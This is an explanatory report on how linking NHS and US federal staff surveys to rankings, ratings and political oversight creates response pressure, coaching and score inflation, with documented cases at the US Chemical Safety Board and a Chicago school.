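# Response pressure, coaching and score inflation in staff surveys used for accountability

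## How staff surveys come to carry consequences

A staff survey is a questionnaire about employees' experience of work, such as whether their manager listens, whether there are enough people to do the job, and whether they would dare to report something dangerous. Employers use the answers to find out what needs fixing. Governments and regulators also use them to judge the employer. A survey is *accountability-linked* when its results affect the organisation's ranking, rating, funding or regulation, or its managers' pay. The people being judged then have a reason to care how staff answer, and they usually have some influence over it.

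Two very large surveys, one of National Health Service (NHS) staff in England and the other of the US federal government's civilian workforce, show how this happens.

### How a large survey works

The NHS Staff Survey has run every year since 2003. It is owned by NHS England, which oversees the health service, and coordinated by the research organisation Picker. Trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health and community services, must take part. According to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure*, 766,285 of the 1.5 million staff invited in autumn 2025 replied. The response rate was 49%, two percentage points lower than in 2024.

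The NHS Staff Survey's *FAQs* describe how the survey is run. Each trust hires an outside contractor and supplies a staff list. Everyone eligible who worked there on 1 September gets an invitation, by email or on paper, and has at least eight weeks to answer. Replies go straight to the contractor, so the employer never sees anybody's questionnaire. Each invitation carries a personal login or ID number, which lets the contractor send reminders only to people who have not answered, block double entries and sort replies by department. The survey is therefore confidential but not strictly anonymous, because the contractor could in principle connect a nurse with her answers. Her manager could not, although the nurse may doubt this. As a further protection, the NHS has a reporting threshold of ten responses, and nobody publishes results for groups with fewer.

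Most of the questionnaire consists of statements such as "I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice", which staff rate on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Analysts summarise the replies either as *percent positive*, the share of answers in the favourable categories (usually "agree" and "strongly agree"), or as a mean score, which converts each answer to a number and averages them. The NHS scores answers from 0 to 10. If five options are scored 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, a move from the middle option to "agree" raises both figures, but a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" raises only the mean. Anyone trying to raise percent positive would therefore do best to focus on persuading undecided staff.

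Picker's coordination centre then weights the data so that each trust's mix of occupations matches that of a typical trust of its type, and publishes results for every trust in the spring. Trusts see their own results earlier, under embargo. For the 2024 survey, trusts received their reports on 25 February 2025 and the centre published the results on 13 March.

### From survey score to league table in the NHS

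NHS England sorts trusts into four segments, from 1 (strong performance, few problems) to 4 (problems in all areas). Its *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* lists the measures used to assign the segments, four of which come from the Staff Survey.

| Scored survey measure, 2026/27 | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Advocacy rate | Two questions, one of them on whether staff would recommend the trust |
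| Raising concerns sub-score | Four questions on whether staff feel safe to speak up and expect action |
| Engagement theme score | Nine questions on motivation, involvement and advocacy |
| Staff standards score | Questions on line management, wellbeing, violence, sexual safety, racism and flexible working |

The raising concerns and engagement scores already counted in 2025/26. The other two are new. Patient Safety Learning noted that the expansion they belong to took the number of measures for acute hospital trusts from 23 to 35. The engagement score includes an advocacy component, so some of the same answers probably count twice.

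The methodology manual for NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* sets out how trusts are placed in segments. Every measure gets a score between 1.00 (best) and 4.00 (worst). NHS England averages these scores, with almost no weighting, and compares the average with fixed thresholds: below 1.94 puts a trust in segment 1, 1.94 to 2.33 in segment 2, 2.34 to 2.77 in segment 3, and anything higher in segment 4. A trust in financial deficit can do no better than segment 3, regardless of its staff survey scores.

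The survey's effect on a trust's average score depends on how many measures apply to the trust. An ambulance trust typically has 18. If it improved by one point on all four survey measures, its average would fall by 4/18, or 0.22, which is more than half the width of segment 2. For an acute trust with 35 measures, the same improvement would lower the average by 0.11. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because the totals of 18 and 35 appear to include "contextual" measures that NHS England reports but does not score. The survey will therefore rarely decide a trust's segment alone, but it can easily move a trust near a threshold into a different segment.

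Under the 2025/26 rules, NHS England scored the raising concerns and engagement results by rank among trusts of the same type. There are eleven ambulance trusts, so if their scores are spread evenly between 1.00 and 4.00, each place is worth about 0.3 of a point, however small the gap in the underlying survey result. A trust could gain without improving its own result if other trusts' results fell, and a trust that inflated its result would push honest trusts down the ranking. (Somewhat inconsistently, the specification describes both results as survey scores but ranks trusts on "% positive responses".) It is less clear whether ranking survives for these measures in 2026/27. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* (2026) results page dates the first results under the new rules to 10 September 2026, but it carried only the older specification, and readers had to request the new one.

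The staff standards score has some odd features as an incentive. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Standards FAQs* (2026) list the questions behind it. The six standards have equal weight, but the one on sexual safety uses a single question, about how often colleagues have subjected the respondent to unwanted sexual behaviour. The racism standard uses only the answers of ethnic minority staff, who will be few in some trusts. NHS England does not score certain patient safety measures because a high count may just mean that people report problems openly. It does score staff reports of violence and harassment, though the same concern might apply to them.

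Public league tables rank trusts first by segment and then by average score. The explanatory notes in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* warn readers not to rely on exact positions, and give the example of a trust near the top whose true rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th, a range that local newspapers are unlikely to report.

More tangible consequences follow when NHS England combines the segment with a separate rating of the board's capability. Trusts that do well on both can become eligible for lighter oversight and more freedom over capital spending. Those at the bottom can expect close scrutiny and probably enforcement action, and their most senior managers may lose pay awards. Regional teams exercise judgement, so none of this is automatic. The survey can also count a second time, because regions may consider a poor staff standards score, for instance one in the bottom quarter,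 when they rate capability, according to NHS Employers.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects health providers and rates them from outstanding to inadequate, relies more on judgement than on a formula. NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England* says CQC uses the survey's results to help decide whom, where and what to inspect, and CQC's *Feedback from staff and leaders* lists staff surveys among the evidence for its assessments. An October 2024 review, whose proposals appear in CQC's *Recommendations*, described the NHS Staff Survey as an effective measure of a trust's culture and proposed including it in inspections of whether a trust is well led.

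CQC is now replacing that assessment framework. In *Our initial response to our public consultation*, CQC committed to dropping numerical scoring and leaving ratings to inspectors' professional judgement, so no fixed number of survey points will secure a better rating. CQC's *Our March update* announced draft frameworks for four sectors, including hospitals. But in *Assessing quality and performance*, CQC says it will use the results of NHS England's oversight when it assesses trusts, so a survey score that has already changed a trust's segment can also reach inspectors indirectly.

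### From agency scores to Congress in the United States

The Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) has no such formula. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, has run it and its predecessor since 2002. An act of Congress requires every agency to survey its staff each year, and taking part in FEVS meets that requirement. The reporting threshold is again ten respondents.

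The Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) has consequences through publicity and political oversight. Hoover, Klevins and colleagues, many of whom helped to build or use the survey, describe these in *Using Survey Findings for Public Action*. The Office of Personnel Management gives managers results for their own units and publishes data for everyone else. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit organisation, used those data to produce a ranking called Best Places to Work in the Federal Government. It did so for more than 20 years, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, until the 2025 survey was cancelled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, draws on FEVS when it recommends reforms. Members of Congress can use the scores to identify the worst performers.

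Hoover and colleagues write that agency managers "may feel there are career consequences" attached to their standing. This is a cautious claim about perception, and the same chapter argues that outside pressure matters less than having an analyst who understands the data and a senior manager who wants to act on them. Still, a ranking can evidently get attention. In 2013, the Department of Commerce's Patent and Trademark Office ranked first among some 300 agency subcomponents for employee satisfaction and commitment, and its Economic Development Administration ranked last. Officials at the Economic Development Administration sought advice from the Patent and Trademark Office and others. A year later, the Economic Development Administration's score had risen by 11.8 points, the biggest improvement of all.

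### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the standard reason for wariness about such numbers in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular test questions.

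Campbell's law says that using a measure to make decisions tends to corrupt both the measure and the work it is meant to track, though people often remember only the first effect. In Texarkana, the test scores stopped measuring learning, and the children also got worse teaching. A staff survey about speaking up is especially exposed to the second effect. If a manager lets staff know that they should answer yes to "I feel safe to speak up", the ward becomes a less safe place to speak up.

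Campbell's law is often confused with Goodhart's law, but it is more useful for understanding survey manipulation because it is about pressure on the people who produce the number. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy, arguing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording. Goodhart's law can apply without any cheating. Suppose that trusts with high engagement scores tend to keep their staff. A trust that tries to raise engagement with free breakfasts may get honest, slightly more cheerful answers but lose just as many nurses as before, so that the correlation between engagement and retention breaks.

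### Four reasons a score can change

Neither law gives any help with a particular rise, such as the 11.8 points at the Economic Development Administration. For that it helps to break the change into parts:

**change in observed score = real change + change in how the same people answer + change in who answers + change in the survey**

A change in a survey score can have four parts. The first is *real change* in what the survey is meant to measure, such as managers listening more or staff feeling safer. The second comes from people who give a different answer although their experience has stayed the same. One cause is *response pressure*, which is anything that makes staff feel that a particular answer, or taking part at all, is expected of them or safer for them. Another is *coaching*, which is telling or hinting to staff how to answer. The third part comes from a shift in the mix of respondents,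 and the fourth from changes to the questions, the scoring or the population covered.

*Score inflation* is the amount by which a rise in scores exceeds the real improvement. It equals the sum of the last three parts, provided the score has risen and that sum is positive. It can happen without bad intent. In 2025, for example, the NHS survey's designers reworded a question on fair promotion, and the new wording alone could have moved that year's summary scores. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) reports that they dropped the question from those scores and recalculated earlier years without it.

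The third part, who replies, is easy to underestimate. Take a trust with 1,000 staff, of whom 600 would answer a question favourably and 400 would not. If half of each group replies, percent positive is 60. The next year nobody's opinion changes, but 60% of the favourable group and only 40% of the unfavourable group reply. Percent positive rises to 69, and the response rate rises from 50% to 52%, which looks reassuring. Weighting by occupation, as the NHS does, would correct for extra replies from a more satisfied occupation, but not for extra replies from the more satisfied staff within an occupation such as nursing.

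An honest participation drive can instead lower the score. Suppose that in the first year 60% of contented staff and 35% of discontented staff replied, giving a score of 72. The trust then gives everyone time to complete the survey during working hours, and 70% of both groups reply. The score drops to 60, which is the correct figure. This is why asking people to take part does not count as coaching, and why a change in who answers is not in itself a sign of manipulation. It matters whether the drive also reaches discontented staff, which the response rate alone cannot show. The NHS Staff Survey's guidance warns trusts against assuming that a higher rate means more representative data.

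Real change can also be hard to distinguish from changed answers. For example, a free breakfast in survey week does make people happier, but only for a morning. The four parts interact too, because new wording may affect new respondents differently from old ones. A trust's headline score gives only the total, so the formula is best used as a list of explanations to check. Separating the parts requires other information, such as answers from the same people in two years, records of who was invited and who replied, or an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same thing that carries no consequences.

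Staff answered the 2025 NHS survey a few months after NHS England published the 2025/26 oversight rules. Scores fell from 6.85 to 6.75 for engagement and from 6.45 to 6.37 for raising concerns, according to NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026). These falls count against large, general inflation that year, unless conditions worsened by even more than the scores did. But national averages are a poor guide to what happened in any single trust, because under a ranking a trust can come out ahead if its scores merely fall less than other trusts' do.

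## Why staff change their answers when results matter

A nurse who thinks her trust handles safety concerns badly may still tick "agree" when the survey asks whether it handles them well, even if no manager has asked her to. She may fear that someone will trace the answer to her, want to keep her trust from falling in the league table, or like her manager and not want to hurt him. The survey score is wrong by the same amount in each case, but the remedies differ. Better anonymity would reassure a nurse who fears being identified, but it would not change the answer of one who ticks "agree" out of loyalty.

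### Fear of exposure

Fear depends on how safe staff think the survey is, and they may think it much less safe than it is. In confidentiality guidance for trusts, the NHS Staff Survey (2026) team calls the issue "a key concern for some staff" and suggests telling them that answers are "completely confidential and anonymous". But the contractor sends reminders only to people who have not replied, so a sceptical employee who gets one can infer that someone is tracking who has responded. A reporting threshold of ten also doesn't protect a unanimous group. If all 12 members of a team reply and the percent positive is zero, their manager knows that none of them gave a favourable answer.

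Written comments are riskier still, and the NHS team asks staff to leave out identifying details. A case at the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces election law, shows what can go wrong. The agency had done badly in FEVS and in the Best Places to Work ranking, so its inspector general, an internal watchdog, hired a contractor to find out why. For the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Root Causes of Low Employee Morale Study* (2016), the contractor interviewed 78 people, ran four focus groups and analysed 185 questionnaires.

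In October 2016 the inspector general, Lynne McFarland, told staff that a senior manager had asked for the study's confidential comments and her office had handed them over. The Center for Public Integrity (2016), an investigative newsroom, reported the story that November. McFarland wrote that the manager had requested the comments on behalf of a joint group of managers and union representatives, and had "misled" her about the reason. The union said it was "absolutely false" that its representatives in the group had taken part in the request. The agency's staff director then confirmed that the manager had shared the comments with him and two other top officials. He said the manager only wanted to understand the morale problem, and he apologised for the distress.

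Both sides therefore agree that the comments reached management, but the deception is the inspector general's allegation. The Center for Public Integrity described no reprisals. McFarland's office had removed names, job titles and other identifying details before releasing the comments. But the FEC had only about 350 employees, and a writer's style or choice of which manager to criticise could have identified some of them. The leak came from a follow-up study, not from FEVS, but an FEC employee filling in the next FEVS might reasonably not have cared about the distinction.

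Many federal employees already have some fear of reprisal. In 2022, when FEVS asked whether they could disclose a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal, 16% of respondents across the government answered negatively and another 14% chose the neutral option. *Whistleblower Reprisal Feared in Key Parts of DHS Watchdog* reports these figures alongside detailed results that the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO) obtained from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security. Among that office's lawyers, whose unit investigates retaliation claims, 35% answered negatively and 20% neutrally. In its San Diego field office, the figures were 35% and 45%.

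This question is about whistleblowing, though, and people who answered it negatively were evidently not too frightened to do so in a survey. In the office's inspections and evaluations branch, 40% answered negatively about reprisal and 66% about whether senior leaders were honest. So many staff who distrust their leaders will still criticise them on a confidential form. We can't tell from these figures how many others held back. Some of the neutral answers in San Diego may have come from people who wanted to disagree. If so, their caution did not affect percent positive, which treats neutral and negative answers alike, but it would have raised a mean score.

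Two questionnaire studies linked fear of retaliation to employees' willingness to give feedback on their supervisors. Kudisch, Fortunato and Smith (2006), in *Contextual and Individual Difference Factors Predicting Individuals’ Desire to Provide Upward Feedback*, asked 153 university employees about a planned scheme for rating their supervisors. Those who feared retaliation more were less keen to give feedback. Smith and Fortunato (2008), in *Factors Influencing Employee Intentions to Provide Honest Upward Feedback Ratings*, surveyed 203 hospital employees. Their intention to rate supervisors honestly depended on whether they expected any good to come of it, how much they feared retaliation, and how capable they felt of giving a rating. Both studies rely on employees' reports of their own wishes or intentions, which may differ from what they would write about a real supervisor.

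### Shared interest in the score

Staff also have a stake in their workplace's reputation. A poor rating can bring in inspectors, put off job applicants and make staff embarrassed to say where they work. A nurse who thinks these consequences are unfair, or that the survey will be used to punish the trust rather than help it, has a reason to answer generously even if nobody could identify her.

Some staff have much more at stake than others. Under the NHS oversight rules, the most senior managers may lose pay awards, while a healthcare assistant probably loses little when a trust drops a segment. But managers fill in the same questionnaire, and in a small organisation their answers could visibly change the results.

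Staff who rate their own team are also partly rating themselves. Kerst (2000), in *The Influence of Individual and Contextual Variables on the Rating Behaviors*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that people consistently rate their own performance higher than anyone else does. Some of that generosity may well extend to "my ward" or "my school", although this is an extrapolation. Accounts from teachers in Chicago, covered in a later section, bear on this more directly.

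### Loyalty and the wish to please

Staff may change their answers out of loyalty, even when they are not afraid and have nothing to gain. A respondent may feel that it is unkind to answer "disagree" about a manager who is doing his best with too few people, or she may give the answer she thinks a good colleague would give. Managers do something similar when they rate their staff. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, cite earlier research in which managers inflated the ratings of subordinates they liked, or did so to encourage loyalty.

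Loyalty is the hardest of these motives to detect, because someone who likes her manager may sincerely believe that he listens. It also does not necessarily cause score inflation. If loyalty or fear affects answers equally every year, each score is too high by the same amount and the trend is still correct. Scores inflate only if the motive gets stronger, which could well happen in the year when a survey is first used for accountability.

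### A simple model of the choice

Consider an employee who has a criticism to make. She answers honestly only if the value of being heard exceeds the expected cost of exposure plus her share of the collective loss:

**V > p × C + g × 100/n**

V is the value she places on being heard, minus any guilt about disloyalty. p is her estimate of the chance of exposure, and C is the harm exposure would do her. The last term is her share of the damage to the organisation. With n respondents, one person switching between a favourable and an unfavourable answer changes percent positive by 100/n points, and g is her personal loss for each point.

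The last term depends entirely on the number of respondents. One person's answer can move percent positive by 2.6 points when there are 38 respondents, but by only 0.02 points when there are 5,000. A body like the US Chemical Safety Board, an accident investigator with a few dozen staff, would have about 38 respondents, and a hospital trust about 5,000.

Suppose an employee values being heard at £20. Exposure would cost her £10,000, but she puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, so the expected cost is £10. Each point off the score costs her another £20. With 38 respondents, honesty costs her £10 plus about £53, so she gives a false answer. With 5,000, it costs £10 plus 40p, so she tells the truth. Now suppose a story like the one at the FEC goes round and she doubles her estimate of the odds. Honesty then costs her £20.40 in the large organisation, so she gives a false answer there too.

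Calculated self-interest should matter mostly in small units, where one person's answer has more effect on the result. Fear and loyalty can affect answers in units of any size, since staff can feel just as guilty about criticising their unit when many colleagues reply. If 200 of 5,000 staff each change a critical answer to a favourable one, percent positive rises by four points, though each of them had little selfish reason to do so. If a rise like this in a large trust did not reflect a real improvement, it would point to fear, a shared norm, coaching or a change in who replied.

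The relevant n is the number of respondents in whichever group's result has consequences. A trust with 5,000 respondents may contain a department with 38, whose head has to explain its scores. Where the consequences depend on a threshold, as in the NHS segments, one answer will nearly always change nothing and very occasionally change a great deal, so g has to be an average over both possibilities. V may also shrink as the group grows. If an employee cares only about getting something fixed, her answer among 5,000 is as unlikely to achieve that as it is to hurt the trust's ranking. In a group that large, employees are mostly weighing the satisfaction of telling the truth against fear and guilt.

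Staff with criticisms can also skip the survey instead of answering falsely. If 38 respondents are split evenly, one critic who switches to a positive answer raises the percent positive from 50 to 52.6, while one who doesn't respond raises it to 51.4. Not responding therefore has about half the effect of a false answer, and most people would feel less guilty about it.

### Named and anonymous raters

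If fear affects ratings, people should rate their managers higher when they have to sign their names. *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings* (1994), a field experiment by David Antonioni, compared employees who signed their ratings of their managers with employees who rated them anonymously. Those who signed gave higher ratings. The managers preferred signed feedback, while the employees were more comfortable with anonymity.

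Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since anonymous raters might be careless or unfair. *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance* (Doyle and Goffin, 2018) compared anonymous raters with raters who were identified to the supervisor and raters who had to answer to an outside consultant. Both forms of accountability generally produced more accurate ratings than anonymity, though not every difference was statistically significant. But the raters may have had little to fear. *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, a thesis by Doyle that seems to describe the same experiment, had 150 participants rate videos of four trainers, who could not retaliate by, for example, assigning them bad shifts. The result is therefore better evidence that accountability makes people pay attention than that employees would be honest about a real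 boss under their own names.

Anonymity can also make criticism less useful. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that managers changed their behaviour less after negative feedback that employees had volunteered anonymously than after negative feedback with names attached. Making feedback compulsory reduced this difference. In the model, anonymity lowers p but may also lower V, because an employee who expects her manager to ignore anonymous complaints has less reason to make one. Anonymity still looks worthwhile for most staff surveys, because the manager receives percentages for a group and would not have talked to each critic anyway. Survey designers can also use techniques that hide individual answers even from whoever collects them.

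### Do people rate more kindly when the ratings count?

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied whether people give different ratings when they know the result will have consequences, which is a separate question from whether they sign their names. Most of these studies told some raters that their ratings would affect pay, promotion or a similar decision, and told others that the ratings were for research or staff development. A meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams pooled the results of 22 such experiments, with a total sample of 57,775.

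| Experiments included | Number of studies | Average rise when ratings counted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 0.32 |
| Managers and others rating people below them | 11 | 0.40 |
| People rating those above them | 8 | 0.09 |
| Raters working in organisations | 8 | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 14 | 0.22 |

The rises are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how far ratings spread around their average, and Jawahar and Williams increased them to allow for unreliable measurement. The raw differences are easier to interpret for a staff survey. If 60% of staff would honestly answer a question favourably, and opinions follow a bell curve, the raw difference of 0.31 for downward ratings would raise percent positive from 60 to about 71. The difference of 0.07 for upward ratings, where subordinates rate superiors, would raise it to about 63.

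The purpose effect is well established for bosses rating staff, but not for staff rating bosses. The estimate for upward ratings has a 95% confidence interval from -0.13 to 0.27, which in the same example would put percent positive anywhere between 55 and 70. That range includes both no effect and one big enough to change a league table substantially. Jawahar and Williams report that the difference between upward and downward ratings is statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.82 reaches the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

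Another problem is that most of these upward studies, judging by their titles, had students rating their teachers rather than employees rating their managers. Students showed a weaker effect than people working in organisations, so the low figure for upward ratings may reflect who the raters were more than whom they rated. Unlike a student whose course ends in June, a nurse may still have the same manager next year. In all these experiments, the consequences also fell on the person rated, whereas a poor survey result can harm the rater's own workplace too.

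Later research has not settled the matter. Kerst asked undergraduates to rate themselves, a peer, a subordinate or a supervisor, for either administrative or developmental purposes. The purpose affected how lenient they were, and the size or direction of the effect depended on whom they were rating. That fits the idea that results for bosses rating staff do not automatically apply to other kinds of rating, but the participants were again students.

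*A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose on the Quality* (Greguras, Robie and colleagues, 2003) measured how much of the variation in real workplace ratings reflected differences between the people rated, rather than the quirks of individual raters and unexplained noise. Quirks and noise accounted for more of the variation than real differences did in every condition. For ratings by subordinates, the share that reflected the person rated was significantly smaller when the ratings had administrative uses than when they were for development. For ratings by peers, the purpose made no difference.

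This is perhaps the most worrying result for accountability-linked surveys, although it does not concern leniency. Attaching consequences to a survey could make its scores a worse guide to which managers are good, even if the average score barely changes. This could happen if some staff flatter their managers while others rate theirs too harshly.

### Exaggerated complaints

Staff would sometimes welcome a bad result, contrary to the model's assumption so far that it hurts the respondent. If a terrible score might bring extra nurses, an outside investigation or a new chief executive, g is negative, and even a fairly content employee has a reason to tick "strongly disagree". Others may want to punish a manager they dislike.

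Bad scores can prompt action. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they led to the morale study at the FEC, and after the comments leaked, the agency's chairman drafted a plan for an ombudsman to handle staff complaints, better training for managers and anonymous reviews of managers by their subordinates. Nothing suggests that FEC staff had exaggerated, but employees elsewhere could conclude that a low enough score gets attention.

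Direct evidence of exaggeration comes from managers' ratings of staff rather than staff ratings of managers. Jawahar and Williams cite research in which managers marked down rebellious subordinates who were otherwise performing well. Employees with a grudge have the same opportunity when they rate their managers, and in an anonymous survey they are less likely to have to justify their answers. How often they mark managers down for this reason can only be inferred.

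The scoring method affects how much staff can lower a result by exaggerating or inventing a grievance. Percent positive gives good protection against exaggeration but none against invention. If an employee mildly disagrees but ticks "strongly disagree", percent positive does not change, because her answer was already unfavourable. On a 0 to 10 scale like the NHS's, the same exaggeration lowers her own score by 2.5 points and the mean among 38 respondents by 0.07. If she really agrees but ticks "strongly disagree", that mean falls by 0.2 and percent positive falls by 2.6 points.

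It is hard to tell a protest from an honest answer. Employees of the Homeland Security inspector general's office wrote an anonymous letter asking the president to remove their boss, according to POGO, which had also called for his removal. Some of the same people may have answered the survey question on whether senior leaders were honest. Their answers could have been a sincere judgement, part of a campaign or both, and a table of percentages would look the same in each case. A manager with bad scores can therefore blame a few malcontents. That excuse is more plausible in a team of 12 than in an organisation of 5,000, where 50 people would have to invent grievances to lower the percent positive by one point.

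## Documented cases of managers steering answers

Some managers try to influence how staff answer by reminding them what could happen if scores are low, explaining which answers help, or suggesting that things are better than they remember. Most of this probably happens in meetings, and the people who hear it have little to gain by reporting it. The documented cases became known because somebody leaked an email, recorded a lecture or complained to a journalist, so they may over-represent the clumsier attempts.

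The documented cases come from a US federal agency, schools in Chicago and New York, and British universities. The evidence varies a lot in quality. In Chicago and at the universities, some of the exact words survive in writing or on tape. The New York cases and much of the federal one depend on what employees told journalists or wrote online, usually anonymously.

### The US Chemical Safety Board

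The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a tiny agency with a long record of poor morale, investigates industrial disasters such as the 2010 BP oil spill. In March 2017 President Trump proposed a budget that would have abolished it and 18 other agencies. That spring a senior adviser to board chair Vanessa Sutherland spoke about FEVS at a staff meeting. According to an employee quoted in Government Executive's *Small Agency’s Employees Say They Felt Pressured to Report Improved Job Satisfaction*, he said congressional staff had warned him that Congress might eliminate the agency if its survey results did not improve significantly.

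Satisfaction rose by 22 points, more than at any other agency with fewer than 1,000 staff, and 89% of employees responded. Sutherland publicly credited the hard work of management and staff.

The employee then sent an anonymous complaint to the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also oversees the CSB, and to three other offices. Daily Caller News Foundation's *EPA Asked To Investigate A Federal Board Controlled By Obama Holdovers*, which is unsympathetic to the board's leadership, quoted the complaint at length. The employee called most CSB staff "miserable" and claimed to have felt pressure, along with most colleagues, to give high scores. But the employee also wrote that the adviser, who had described a danger from Congress, "never said we had to increase the scores" and never suggested that managers would retaliate. A second employee who had attended the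 meeting told Government Executive that it had created pressure to improve the scores.

Sutherland denied trying to influence anyone. She said that nobody told staff how to answer and that she could not have known who had filled in the survey. She agreed that she had told staff what the government would examine if it wanted to close the agency, including its investigations, governance and morale, and that they would have to work on those things. She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Congress itself had named the survey as one element it would consider. She admitted that, in hindsight, she perhaps should have been less candid.

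The two sides largely agree on what staff heard but disagree about whether it changed their answers. Both accounts describe response pressure. It is less clear that it was coaching, because nobody recommended a particular answer, although staff could easily tell which answers were wanted. The case also complicates the argument for banning such messages. If Congress really was going to look at the survey, the adviser was passing on true information about people's jobs, and a chair who kept it from them would also have behaved badly.

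Sutherland attributed the rise to improvements at the agency, pointing to new board members and staff, more frequent meetings, a newsletter, a code of conduct and a committee on workplace improvement. Scores had been so low under her predecessor, who left under pressure in 2015, that there was "no place to go but up". Some evidence supports her explanation. Satisfaction had already risen by 12 points in 2016, before the alleged pressure, according to Government Executive's *Good, Bad and Familiar News at the Chemical Safety Board*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2018) dropped personnel management from its list of the agency's main problems, because the CSB had carried out all but one of 18 recommendations from an earlier review. This is evidence that procedures improved, but it doesn't necessarily mean that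 staff were happier.

OPM's *Annual Employee Survey (AES) Report Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* (2019) gives several years of results for individual questions. The satisfaction score appears to be the average percent positive on four questions about whether staff would recommend the agency and how satisfied they are with their job, their pay and the organisation. This average matches the published scores for 2015 to 2017, so it should also give the right figures for the next two years.

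| Percent positive at the CSB | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 36 | 48 | 70 | 52 | 56 |
| Would recommend the agency as a place to work | 29 | 40 | 68 | 41 | 44 |
| Senior leaders are honest | 12 | 33 | 68 | 44 | 56 |
| Could report a violation without fear of reprisal | 20 | 34 | 56 | 59 | 47 |
| Number of respondents | 31 | 33 | 32 | 28 | 21 |

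The agency had 32 respondents in 2017. An 89% response rate among the 43 employees Government Executive mentioned would have meant 38, so most likely only 36 were eligible. Turnout can't explain the 22-point rise, because it was slightly higher the year before, when 33 of 36 staff replied, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *2016 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* (2016). Among 32 people, a rise of that size means about seven more favourable answers to each question.

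In 2018 the scores fell back. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, argued that this supported the complaint. PEER's *Morale Cratering at Chemical Safety Board* reported that answers had become more negative on 61 of 72 questions. (OPM's later tables give 59 of 71, a similar share.) PEER was not neutral, because it was representing a former CSB manager in a dispute with the agency, but its argument is reasonable. If staff had flattered the agency in 2017 to save it and told the truth a year later, the scores would look much like this.

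Other events could have lowered even honest scores in 2018. Sutherland announced her resignation in May, and employees voted to join a union the same month. If the survey ran at about the same time of year as in 2019, from late May to early July, staff were answering it while their chair was leaving. PEER itself counted four changes of leadership since 2015 and a fall in the number of investigators from 20 to about nine. Some of the contented respondents of 2017 may also have left.

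The president proposed abolishing the CSB again in March 2018. If fear of abolition had raised the 2017 scores, one might expect the second proposal to have kept them high. But Congress had funded the agency despite the first proposal, so staff had good reason to take the second less seriously.

The scores also did not fall all the way back. On 51 of the 71 questions, percent positive was still higher in 2018 than in 2016, and the result on reporting violations without fear even rose a little. The most natural reading is that the agency did improve under Sutherland and that something temporary also raised the 2017 scores. That could have been false answers or a burst of optimism and, with only 32 respondents, partly chance. Large swings happen there without any known coaching. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Has Largest Gains in Three Key Areas Among Very Small Agencies* (2024) reported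 another jump in 2023, again under new leadership.

In February 2018, the CSB ran its own survey about internal communications. Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘This Place Is So Toxic’* published some of the comments, in which employees accused managers of propaganda and of not caring about employees. One respondent doubted that the comments were anonymous but thought commenting was worth the risk. These complaints make the previous year's very positive FEVS results look odd. Still, comment boxes attract the angriest employees, and nobody knows how those employees had answered FEVS.

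No inquiry appears to have published a finding on the complaint. The EPA inspector general's office would neither confirm nor deny receiving it, and the office's June 2018 report discussed morale at the CSB without mentioning the complaint. Government Executive's *Chemical Safety Board Chair Needs Broader Authority, IG Says* (2018) reported that two Republican House chairmen had asked Sutherland for documents on how the agency had raised its scores. They wrote to the White House that August about years of mismanagement at the CSB, but Government Executive's *House Republicans Urge White House to Stabilize Chemical Safety Board* (2018) reports no conclusion about the survey. By then the agency was citing its 2017 gains in a staffing plan.

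The anonymous employee had suggested the obvious test of asking CSB staff whether they had felt pressured. An investigator could have asked all 32 respondents in a few days.

### A principal's email in Chicago

On 27 February 2017 the principal of South Loop Elementary School in Chicago emailed her teachers about the district's annual survey, My Voice, My School. She told them to "either strongly agree or strongly disagree" and to avoid neutral answers because they hurt the school's scores. WTTW, the city's public television station, obtained the email and reported it later that year.

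The survey made up 10% of an elementary school's official rating. South Loop also had more at stake than most schools. The district was building it a new site for about $60 million and planned to convert a neighbouring school, the National Teachers Academy, into a high school, sending its younger pupils to South Loop. Parents at the academy believed theirs was the better school, and a poor survey result for South Loop would have been useful to them.

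In 2016 the school did well in only one of the survey's five areas, involving families. It was weak on support for students and neutral on leadership, teaching and collaboration between teachers. In 2017 it scored "strong" or "very strong" in all five.

The survey's rules forbid school leaders from influencing or suggesting answers, and WTTW thought the email appeared to break them. The district had already reviewed the matter and found no violation, although its spokesman added that principals should direct staff to the published guidance. The principal did not respond to WTTW.

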